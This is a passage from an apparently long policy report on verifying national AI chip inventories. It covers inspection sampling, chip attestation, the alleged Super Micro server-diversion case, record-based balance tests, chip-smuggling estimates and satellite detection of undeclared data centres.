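The sample also has to cover all the sites. If the state has taken 10,000 chips from one site, and those are half the chips there, six checks at every site would give inspectors a 98% chance of finding at least one gap. Examining 60 chips at each of five randomly chosen sites would also make 300 checks and would be cheaper, but the inspectors would have only a 10% chance of visiting the site with the missing chips.

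### When fakes can pass

So far, every check has been perfect. In practice, an inspector may look at a fake and accept it. If q is the chance that a check exposes a fake, the formula becomes:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − q × m/N)^n

If each fake passes half the time (q = 0.5), the inspectors need about 600 checks instead of 300, still only 12 per site, to keep a 95% chance of catching at least one of 10,000 fakes.

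However, doubling the sample helps only if the inspectors' mistakes are independent. The state probably makes all its fakes to the same design, so an inspector who is fooled by one may be fooled by all of them. If there is a 50% chance that the design defeats the inspectors' method altogether, the chance of detection can't exceed 50%, however many chips they examine. A better test would therefore help more against good fakes than a larger sample would.

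Reading serial numbers is the weakest test, because a cheater can copy a label or, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, move it from one chip to another. They suggest screening chips by serial number first and then confirming with attestation, which takes more time and equipment.

Attestation, which relies on the secret key inside the chip, is harder to cheat. The inspector sends a new random number each time, so the operator can't reuse an old reply. The inspector then checks the reply against the manufacturer's record for that chip.

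A correct answer proves that the real chip replied, but not that the chip is in the server in front of the inspector. A replica could pass the question over the internet to the real chip in another country and return its answer. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the server from all outside networks before they ask. They can also time the reply, as remote location checks do.

Attestation also depends on trusting the manufacturer. A state that controls its own chip makers could obtain the keys and copy them into cheap hardware that would pass attestation. A timed test would help. If the server must finish a large calculation within a few seconds, with no outside connection, only a real accelerator can do it.

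With those precautions, attestation could cover every running chip in the country instead of only a sample. Software could prompt all of them to reply within the same few minutes, which would prevent a state from using one chip to fill two places on the list. The inspectors' random visits would then only have to confirm that the replies came from the declared racks.

### The replica servers in the Super Micro case

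A recent criminal case suggests how far people will go to pass an inspection. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

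The US Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment. In 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and claimed to be their final user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. At $30,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000 chips. The true number is probably lower because server prices also cover other parts, but the purchases may have approached the size of the imaginary country's secret warehouse.

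Super Micro's own compliance staff wanted to see the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants therefore staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. They allegedly showed some of them to company auditors in August 2025 and prepared them again for an inspection by the Commerce Department. According to the US Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker before that second visit unpacking the replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the replicas back in the manufacturer's boxes.

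The defendants are also accused of manipulating audits and falsifying documents. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Chang managed access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-center space for everything it had bought. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the indictment, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection.

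Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court will sentence Sun in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared before it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. In November, prosecutors were still investigating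 whether others had helped to smuggle the company's products, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*.

### What inspectors can learn from it

If the allegations are true, a larger sample would have made no difference. When nearly every box in a warehouse holds a replica, inspectors will discover the fraud if they switch on the first server they open, but may miss it if they only read stickers, even a thousand of them. Avellar and Grunewald likewise recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, examine labels and stickers for tampering, and check the people they meet against the credentials they received beforehand.

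The alleged scheme relied on storage, where nobody expects a server to be running. Testing stored servers on site is often impractical, because an eight-chip server needs roughly eight kilowatts, at the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, and many warehouses can't power and cool even a few of them. Inspectors could instead pick boxes at random, seal them, and accompany them to a data center for testing. A state could also agree to keep only a small part of its chips in storage, so that most of the baseline consists of machines that can be tested where they are installed.

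Cameras recorded Sun and the broker, so inspectors could also ask for a site's recordings from the days before a visit and treat any gap in them as a discrepancy.

Documents alone would probably not have exposed the scheme. In 2024, after Super Micro's auditor resigned, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone was evading export controls. Gerut notes that, according to dates in the court records, the alleged smuggling was already under way. Eleven is a small sample, but reviewing more transactions would have helped little if the conspirators had written consistent paperwork for all of them.

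Avellar and Grunewald want accredited private auditors to take over much of the inspection work because BIS has too few staff. No such accreditation system exists yet. The inspectorate should assign auditors itself, because letting the chips' owner choose and pay the auditor would recreate the weakness that prosecutors describe in their claim about a friendly auditor.

A government could fake its way through an inspection better than three businessmen could, because it could build replicas that light up, draw power and get warm, without fearing arrest by its own police. That makes attestation and timed calculations more important for a treaty than for export control.

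### Checks without a visit

Foreign inspectors can't be at every site all the time, and states may resist frequent visits to protect secrets. Avellar and Grunewald compare several cheaper checks with in-person visits. They rate the methods for export control, where the question is whether a chip is still in an authorised place or country.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Access it requires | How a cheater might defeat it |
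|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forge papers or hide behind other companies |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Stage replicas and impersonate staff |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only | Replace the live picture with a synthetic one |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Stage the rooms or alter the picture |
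| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Swap serial numbers or send a replica |

Synthetic video is the main threat to both camera methods, since AI can now generate false video in real time. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald recommend using devices with their own cryptographic identity, so that the auditor knows which one produced the video, and placing each camera in view of another. They also mention a nuclear inspection system that combines cameras with laser scanners around guarded items, so a cheater would have to deceive both kinds of sensor at once. The IAEA's purpose-built cameras are not for sale, so data centers would have to use commercial ones.

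In a live video walkthrough, a staff member carries the camera and the auditor gives directions. The auditor may ask to see a particular rack, have a server opened, or have the staff member hold up a code the auditor has just made up. This makes prerecorded video useless and leaves very little time to fake footage. But a camera can't show that a chip works, and an operator with good replicas could follow every instruction without being caught. Video is therefore more useful for monitoring a site after inspectors have tested its chips than for compiling the baseline.

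In a return request, owners send chips to inspectors instead of hosting a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chips and send them back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. The offices would need secure storage and people trained to recognise swapped labels and replicas, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

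Losing a few chips would hardly affect owners. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that technicians replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. At that rate, the imaginary country would already replace 4,500 chips a year, and 300 return requests would add about 7% to that number. BIS could also lend owners chips from a reserve while theirs are away.

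The high rating needs a qualification for a treaty baseline, because return requests are good at detecting chips that have left a country but weak at detecting chips that have moved within it. A chip that reaches an embassy in Kuala Lumpur within a day was probably in or near Malaysia when the request went out. That is what an export official wants to know, but treaty inspectors also need to know which building the chip came from. If the imaginary country had moved declared chips to a secret site 200 kilometres away, staff could pull the requested ones and deliver them within hours. Inspectors already inside a building could apply the same idea with a much shorter deadline, such as giving staff an hour to bring them the chosen chips.

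### Recording and resolving discrepancies

Even an honest list of a million chips will contain mistakes. Someone mistypes a number, or a technician replaces a faulty chip and forgets to update the inventory. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong for such reasons, 3,000 checks will find about three errors even if the country is hiding nothing.

The number of discrepancies is a first guide to their cause. If 10,000 chips were also missing, inspectors would find about 33 discrepancies in the same 3,000 checks. If only 1,000 were missing, they would find about six, which an honest but careless operator could produce by chance.

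Inspectors therefore have to pursue each case. If the cause is a clerical error, the operator can produce a real chip with a slightly different number, whereas a diverted chip leaves an empty slot or a replica. If the operator says that a chip broke, inspectors can ask for it, provided that the agreement requires states to keep broken chips until someone certifies their destruction.

Inspectors need good records of what they check. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors photograph the equipment, with the time and location stamped on each picture, and save the matching inventory entries. The final report would list the serial numbers they verified, each discrepancy, the operator's explanation or proposed correction, and any follow-up they recommend. For a baseline, inspectors should also correct the equipment list so that the next team doesn't have to investigate the same error again.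 If a site has several unexplained discrepancies, inspectors should check a second, larger sample before they leave, while the exits are still closed.

### What inspections cost

In 2023, Mauricio Baker estimated that chip inspections would be about as burdensome as nuclear inspections, or less so, counting both funding and interruptions to facilities. The estimate would hold only if ordinary consumer chips offered no loophole.

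Shavit put the stock of chips at hundreds of thousands in 2023, and Koopmanschap and Barten put it at 20.2 million in 2026. If the two figures count roughly the same products, the stock has grown at least twentyfold.

That growth doesn't overturn the estimate, which allowed for a far larger stock. By the sampling formula, inspectors would need about 6,000 checks for a 95% chance of detecting that 10,000 chips were missing from the world's stock. If as few as 1,000 missing chips were dangerous, they would need about 60,000 checks, still fewer than the roughly 165,000 seals and other items in the IAEA's yearly total.

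Governments would still have to pay for an inspectorate they do not have. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect that to close the gap.

When the IAEA has concluded that a state with an additional protocol has no undeclared nuclear facilities, it inspects the declared ones less often and takes fewer samples. Diverted material is less of a danger if the state has no secret plant to send it to. Evidence that a chip declaration is complete could likewise reduce the checks needed at declared sites.

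Sampling reduces the work of checking declared chips, but it can't find undeclared ones. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive inspections, although Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. Those inspections still missed Iraq's hidden programme. Similarly, inspectors who draw serial numbers from the imaginary country's list will never pick one of the 100,000 undeclared chips in its warehouse, even if they examine all 1,000,000 declared chips.

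## Using production and sales records to find omissions

Inspectors can use records of chip production, sales and any cross-border shipments to work out how many chips a country should have, and then compare the result with its declaration. This can reveal chips that the state left off its list, because these events often happened before anyone had a reason to hide the chips.

### The balance test

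The calculation resembles the account that inspectors keep after the baseline, but it goes back to the country's first AI chips:

unaccounted chips = made at home + imported − exported − verifiably scrapped − declared

As before, scrapped chips count only if someone has verified their destruction.

Suppose the imaginary country's records give the following figures. Each error is one standard deviation, so the true value lies within that distance of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

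| Entry | Thousands of chips | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 900 | ±18 |
| Made at home | 200 | ±20 |
| Exported | −50 | ±5 |
| Scrapped | −30 | ±6 |
| Declared, and confirmed by inspectors | −1,000 | negligible |
| **Unaccounted** | **20** | **±28** |

The errors partly cancel if they are independent, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(18² + 20² + 5² + 6²) = √785 ≈ 28

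Inspectors who had only production and sales records could not tell from a gap of 20,000 chips whether a country was honest or hiding a cluster of 10,000 chips. An honest country, whose true gap is zero, would show a gap of at least 20,000 chips about 24% of the time, compared with about 36% for a country hiding such a cluster.

Inspectors also have to decide how large a gap should trigger an investigation. If they accept a 5% chance of accusing an honest country, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 times the error, or about 46,000 chips. A country hiding 10,000 chips would then set it off only 10% of the time. To keep false alarms at 5% and also miss the hidden cluster only 5% of the time, they need an error small enough that:

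10,000 = (1.645 + 1.645) × error

The error can therefore be only about 3,000 chips, or 0.3% of the declared stock.

| Quality of the records | Total error | Alarm set at | Chance of catching 10,000 hidden chips | Hidden chips caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 28,000 | 46,000 | 10% | 92,000 |
| Home production known exactly | 20,000 | 32,000 | 13% | 65,000 |
| Home production and imports known exactly | 8,000 | 13,000 | 36% | 26,000 |
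| Accurate enough for a 10,000-chip cluster | 3,000 | 5,000 | 95% | 10,000 |

Inspectors need good records of production, imports, exports, and scrap. Even if the production and import records were perfect, uncertainty about exports and scrap would still leave too large an error.

If the imaginary country had openly bought the 100,000 undeclared chips in its warehouse, the gap would be around 100,000, and inspectors would notice it 97% of the time, even with the poor records in the example. If the chips had been smuggled in, they would be missing from both the import records and the declaration, so they would not change the gap. Unlike random error, smuggling always makes the import figure too low.

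A negative gap means the records are incomplete. If a state declares 200,000 more chips than the records can account for, the records have missed at least that many. This could easily happen if an agreement offered an amnesty for smuggled chips and owners came forward.

### Counting items and measuring material

The IAEA runs the same kind of calculation for nuclear material, and some states' declarations have failed it. The calculation is less precise for material in bulk. In a plant that dissolves spent reactor fuel, for example, plutonium flows through tanks and pipes as a liquid, so the operator has to measure it. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as large as 80 kilograms, even if the operator is honest and keeps perfect records. That is ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its yardstick for a first bomb.

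Chips can be counted individually, so inspectors don't have to estimate quantities. If the manufacturers provide the serial numbers of all 900,000 imported chips, inspectors can look for each number in the declaration, the export records and the scrap certificates. When a number is missing from all three, they can question the chip's last known buyer. If clerical errors affect one entry in 1,000, about 900 properly accounted-for chips will fail to match, few enough for inspectors to resolve one at a time. An error below 3,000 chips is therefore achievable for imports, provided that complete lists exist and their holders release them.

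The lists also need a shared cut-off date, as the declaration does. If the imaginary country imported 300,000 of its chips in the past year, a one-month delay between the seller's entry and the buyer's would put 25,000 chips in one record and not the other, which is more than the gap in the example. Such delays are normal. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may take weeks or months more to reach a data center and start running. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025.

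### Who holds the records

| Term | Useful records | Who has them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at home | Silicon wafers processed, chips packaged, memory bought | Chip factories, packaging firms, memory makers | The inspected state may control these companies |
| Imported | Sales ledgers, export filings, bills of lading, customs entries | Chip designers, server makers, distributors, carriers, customs offices in both countries | Smuggling and later resale |
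| Exported | Sales and shipping papers, customs entries | Exporters, and customs in the receiving country | A state could invent exports to close a gap |
| Scrapped | Destruction certificates, repair logs | Data-center operators, recyclers | Few certificates from before the agreement |
| Declared | The register of chips | The state and the inspectors | Reliable only once inspectors have checked it |

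For American chips, much of the import record already exists. Avellar and Grunewald explain that exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves, and that the Commerce Department and US customs can read these filings, which are not public. Chips are harder to trace after the first sale, because a few large distributors pass them on to many small resellers around the world, and the later records belong to foreign companies. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip, so they propose tracing a random sample. This is a sensible way to check whether exporters obey the rules, but inspectors can't use a sample to identify which of 900,000 chips are missing.

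Customs figures are a poor substitute for company records because chips often travel inside other products. A chip inside a finished server, for example, may appear in customs data only as part of a computer. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, from the US think tank AEI, estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds, but domestic production and reported chip imports account for only half of that amount.

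Customs data are more useful when inspectors compare records from both ends of a route. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. If these servers cost as much per chip as those in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would correspond to roughly 100,000 chips. The mismatch doesn't show how many of the servers contained restricted chips, but it gives investigators a route and a period to examine.

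Governments are also creating new records. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the US rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centers that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. The rule also adds case-by-case licensing for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion.

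### The world's chips and their owners

Public data are much less precise than the records in the example. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's ownership data to report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each chip by its speed with 8-bit numbers, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 units. The totals confirm this. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts at roughly 25% of the world's total, so the total must be about 20 million in the same unit. The difference matters for a declaration that lists physical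 chips. For example, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter relaying Epoch AI's newer data on imports, puts China's share at 18% of the chips supplied since 2022 but less than 10% of the computing power.

Most of the traced total can be reconstructed from the holdings of seven companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. The AI developer xAI had about 550,000, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 850,000. Together, the seven held about 15.7 million.

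This tracing relies on revenue estimates, though, because nobody followed individual chips. Nvidia does not publish a list of its buyers, but it has said that its largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using financial analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, which gives Microsoft about 21% of the revenue and Meta 11% to 13%. It then converts revenue into numbers of chips. For most of the underlying sales figures, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges that run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times the estimate. With that uncertainty, the imaginary country's 900,000 imports could be from 600,000 to 1,350,000.

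Company accounts can give better estimates when a company discloses a lot. CoreWeave reported that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip including the rest of the equipment. For 2025 it reported only its power capacity, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that, allowing for the higher consumption of newer models. It estimated that CoreWeave had about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, including those waiting for installation, with a 90% range of 507,000 to 534,000. As a check, the chips in operation should have earned about $4.9 billion that year at typical rental prices, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. This is an unusually good estimate, but its standard error is about 8,000 chips for one company, more than the 3,000 that inspectors could tolerate for a whole country.

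Chips can be untraced without being hidden. Those in Epoch AI's category of other owners are untraced because Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of the category, but their owners may be running them openly. The category includes Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, and dozens of smaller cloud companies. It also includes data centers that governments have promoted in countries such as France, Canada and Singapore. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, since open sources place only 15% of the stock at identified sites.

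Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI's data cover five chip designers and leave out smaller Chinese ones such as Cambricon. The 1.12 million units attributed to China also have no breakdown by company, and a company with a known number of chips could still hide some of them.

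The total is also out of date, since it describes the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's stock at the end of 2025. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped another 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The world's stock will therefore more than double by the end of 2026, and the same percentage error in the estimate will amount to more than twice as many chips.

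### Smuggled chips

China's share of the world's AI computing power is just over 5% in the ownership data, which does not include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is larger than the total of about 400,000 H100-equivalents that Nvidia had officially sold there since 2022. If the central estimate is right, China's share was closer to 9%.

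The estimate combines two methods. Every smuggled chip has to leave legal trade and then reach a buyer in China, so investigators can estimate the flow at either end.

To estimate how many chips were smuggled, Epoch AI collected indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected cases. Its final estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

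Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from sales in China, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found dozens of dealers, whose sales ranged from a few hundred chips a year to more than 10,000. After allowing for buyers who smuggle chips for themselves, Epoch AI estimated a total of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two results are reassuringly close, but several cases appear in both. Earlier estimates are not fully independent either. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst writing for ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Zakaria started from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, which had a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's count of dealers also draws on Grunewald and Fist's work. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become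 a National Security Priority* (2025), published by their think tank, CNAS, cites six news outlets whose evidence pointed to tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024.

Two cases also account for about 90% of the alleged computing power. One is the Super Micro case. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and the suspicion against it comes from a small balance test. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only 86,000 at its sites:

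136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

The missing chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit, or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

Searches of public documents find only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy perhaps 450 H100s. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

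For a baseline, the width of the range of smuggling estimates matters more than its midpoint. The range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 hidden clusters of 10,000 each. If China declared every smuggled chip, foreign inspectors could not tell from these estimates whether the declaration was complete. If it declared none, they would be confident that many were missing but would not know where to look.

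### Chips made in China

Supporters of chip tracking rely on the supply chain being concentrated, and this concentration also helps inspectors estimate past production. An AI chip needs three scarce inputs: wafers from an advanced factory, packaging that joins the parts together, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the processor with data. TSMC dominates the packaging method that most frontier chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three producers of HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Two Chinese companies have since begun to produce it.

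To check sales figures, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how many chips each designer produced, works out how many wafers and how much packaging and memory those chips required, and compares the result with the total supply. Inspectors could run the calculation in reverse, using the amount of memory a chip maker received to work out the largest number of chips it could have finished.

This is how Epoch AI estimates the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Before US export controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million units of foreign memory, called stacks, with 16 gigabytes in each. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei:

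13 million × 16 × 0.8 ≈ 166 million gigabytes

By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 chips with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 with 128. Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails, so these chips used up:

(300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million gigabytes

The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for about 280,000 more of the larger chips, after the same allowance for failures. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because smuggled memory had already replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It then adds the chips that Huawei could make with other memory in 2026.

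| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| **Total** | **1,500,000** |

The total is almost twice the 800,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. Because Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, it amounts to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The highest share that Epoch AI's ranges allow is 6%. If Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, China's total output in 2026 would be around 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

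Some of the inputs are weak. To estimate smuggled memory, Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory whose revenue had risen sharply, treated the excess revenue as coming from smuggling, and divided it by an assumed price per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Sales figures provide a rough check on Epoch AI's chip counts. Huawei expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Dividing these figures by the counts gives average prices of $8,000 and $9,400 per chip. These prices make the counts plausible, but this check would not reveal an error of 10% or 20%.

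Inspectors should base the calculation on whichever input is scarcest. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 that wafers would no longer limit Huawei's production. An estimate based on wafers alone would then be far higher than the number of chips Huawei had enough memory to finish.

A supplier's records can also misidentify the buyer even when the quantities are accurate. In 2024, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through a shell company, despite US export controls. TSMC would have known how many wafers it had sold, but an inspector who searched its accounts for Huawei would not have found these sales. Inspectors therefore have to account for all of a supplier's output, including sales to customers who seem to have nothing to do with AI.

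Foreign records are becoming less useful as China makes more of its own parts. According to Epoch AI, only about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips contain foreign HBM, and its stockpile of that memory should run out during the year. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Huawei will be able to make around a million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese HBM. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million in 2030.

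For those chips, inspectors would depend mainly on Chinese companies' records. If they could estimate Huawei's 2026 output only to within 10%, the margin of error would be 88,000 H100-equivalents, almost thirty times what they could tolerate if they wanted to find a cluster of 10,000. To reduce it, they would need the factories' lists of serial numbers, and they would have to compare those lists with deliveries of wafers and memory to find omitted batches.

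## Finding sites that were never declared

Production and sales records can show that chips are missing from a declaration, but not which building they are in, and smuggled chips may never appear in those records. Inspectors then have to look for the building. They can look for its heat, because a data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat that it has to release.

### What a data center gives away

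Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group recognises AI data centers in satellite images for its public catalogue. Analysts look for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, usually on the roof or around the building. They also look for a row of backup generators along one side and an electrical substation nearby. A factory or warehouse may have one of these, but seldom all three. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

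These features vary between countries. Chinese operators often put substations inside plain buildings, as do some operators in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside.

The cooling equipment also indicates how large a site is. Epoch AI counts the units, estimates the capacity of each from details such as the number and width of its fans, and calculates:

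power for computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. It expects its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a site with 100,000 chips from one with 10,000, provided that the analyst has identified the type of cooling. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

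Construction is the easiest stage to notice. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show fans, but they are frequent and show when someone clears land or puts up a large building. Analysts can then buy sharper images of only those places. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so if the imaginary country covers 500,000 square kilometres, imaging all of it once would cost $7.5 million at the lowest price and $150 million at $300. The time to catch a site under construction is short, because the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

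Infrared images can show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart expect a data center to stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run constantly. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal image of a bitcoin mine with visibly warm cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. An inspector looking for AI chips would have trouble telling such a mine from an AI data center, because a large bitcoin mine gives off heat in much the same way.

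A data center contains many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that documents from the suppliers of these components could reveal hidden sites. These documents are useful because they are separate from the chip records. Someone who has smuggled in 10,000 chips without leaving a trace still has to buy cooling and electrical equipment for about 10 megawatts.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

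Koopmanschap and Barten work out how these signals weaken as a site gets smaller. The table combines their figures for the three smaller sizes with Epoch AI's data on large sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Rows of large cooling towers or chillers | Other very large data centers; the largest bitcoin mines; heavy industry |
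| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide; smelters, paper mills, large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hotels and supermarkets | More data centers than at 10 MW; the 3% of US commercial buildings with central chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide; the 43% of US commercial buildings with similar units |

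The counts of data centers date from 2023 and probably leave out many company-owned and Chinese sites.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres, so each square metre gives off around 5 kilowatts, as much as two or three electric heaters. To remove that much heat, operators use equipment that is economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so Koopmanschap and Barten call an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building anomalous. However, if the imaginary country has a million small commercial buildings, 30,000 of them might have a cooling tower, and analysts would have to judge from the size of each tower whether it cools more than offices.

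At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers no longer distinguish a computing site, because hospitals use the same kind. At 100, the installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Photographs from aircraft are sharper than satellite images but still show only the outside, and a state can refuse to let the aircraft in.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centers draw nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, but cold stores, telephone exchanges and bitcoin mines also draw nearly constant power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, and some reach 500 megawatts. For a 100-kilowatt site, the United States alone has millions of electricity customers of comparable size. Verifiers also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a state hiding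 a site can withhold.

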